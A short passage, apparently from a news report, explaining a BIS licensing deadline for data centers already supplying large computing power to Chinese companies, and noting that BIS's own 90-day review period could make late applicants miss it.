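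Under the rule, data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that miss the deadline risk future export restrictions. BIS also has up to 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applies in December could miss the deadline even if BIS decides on time.
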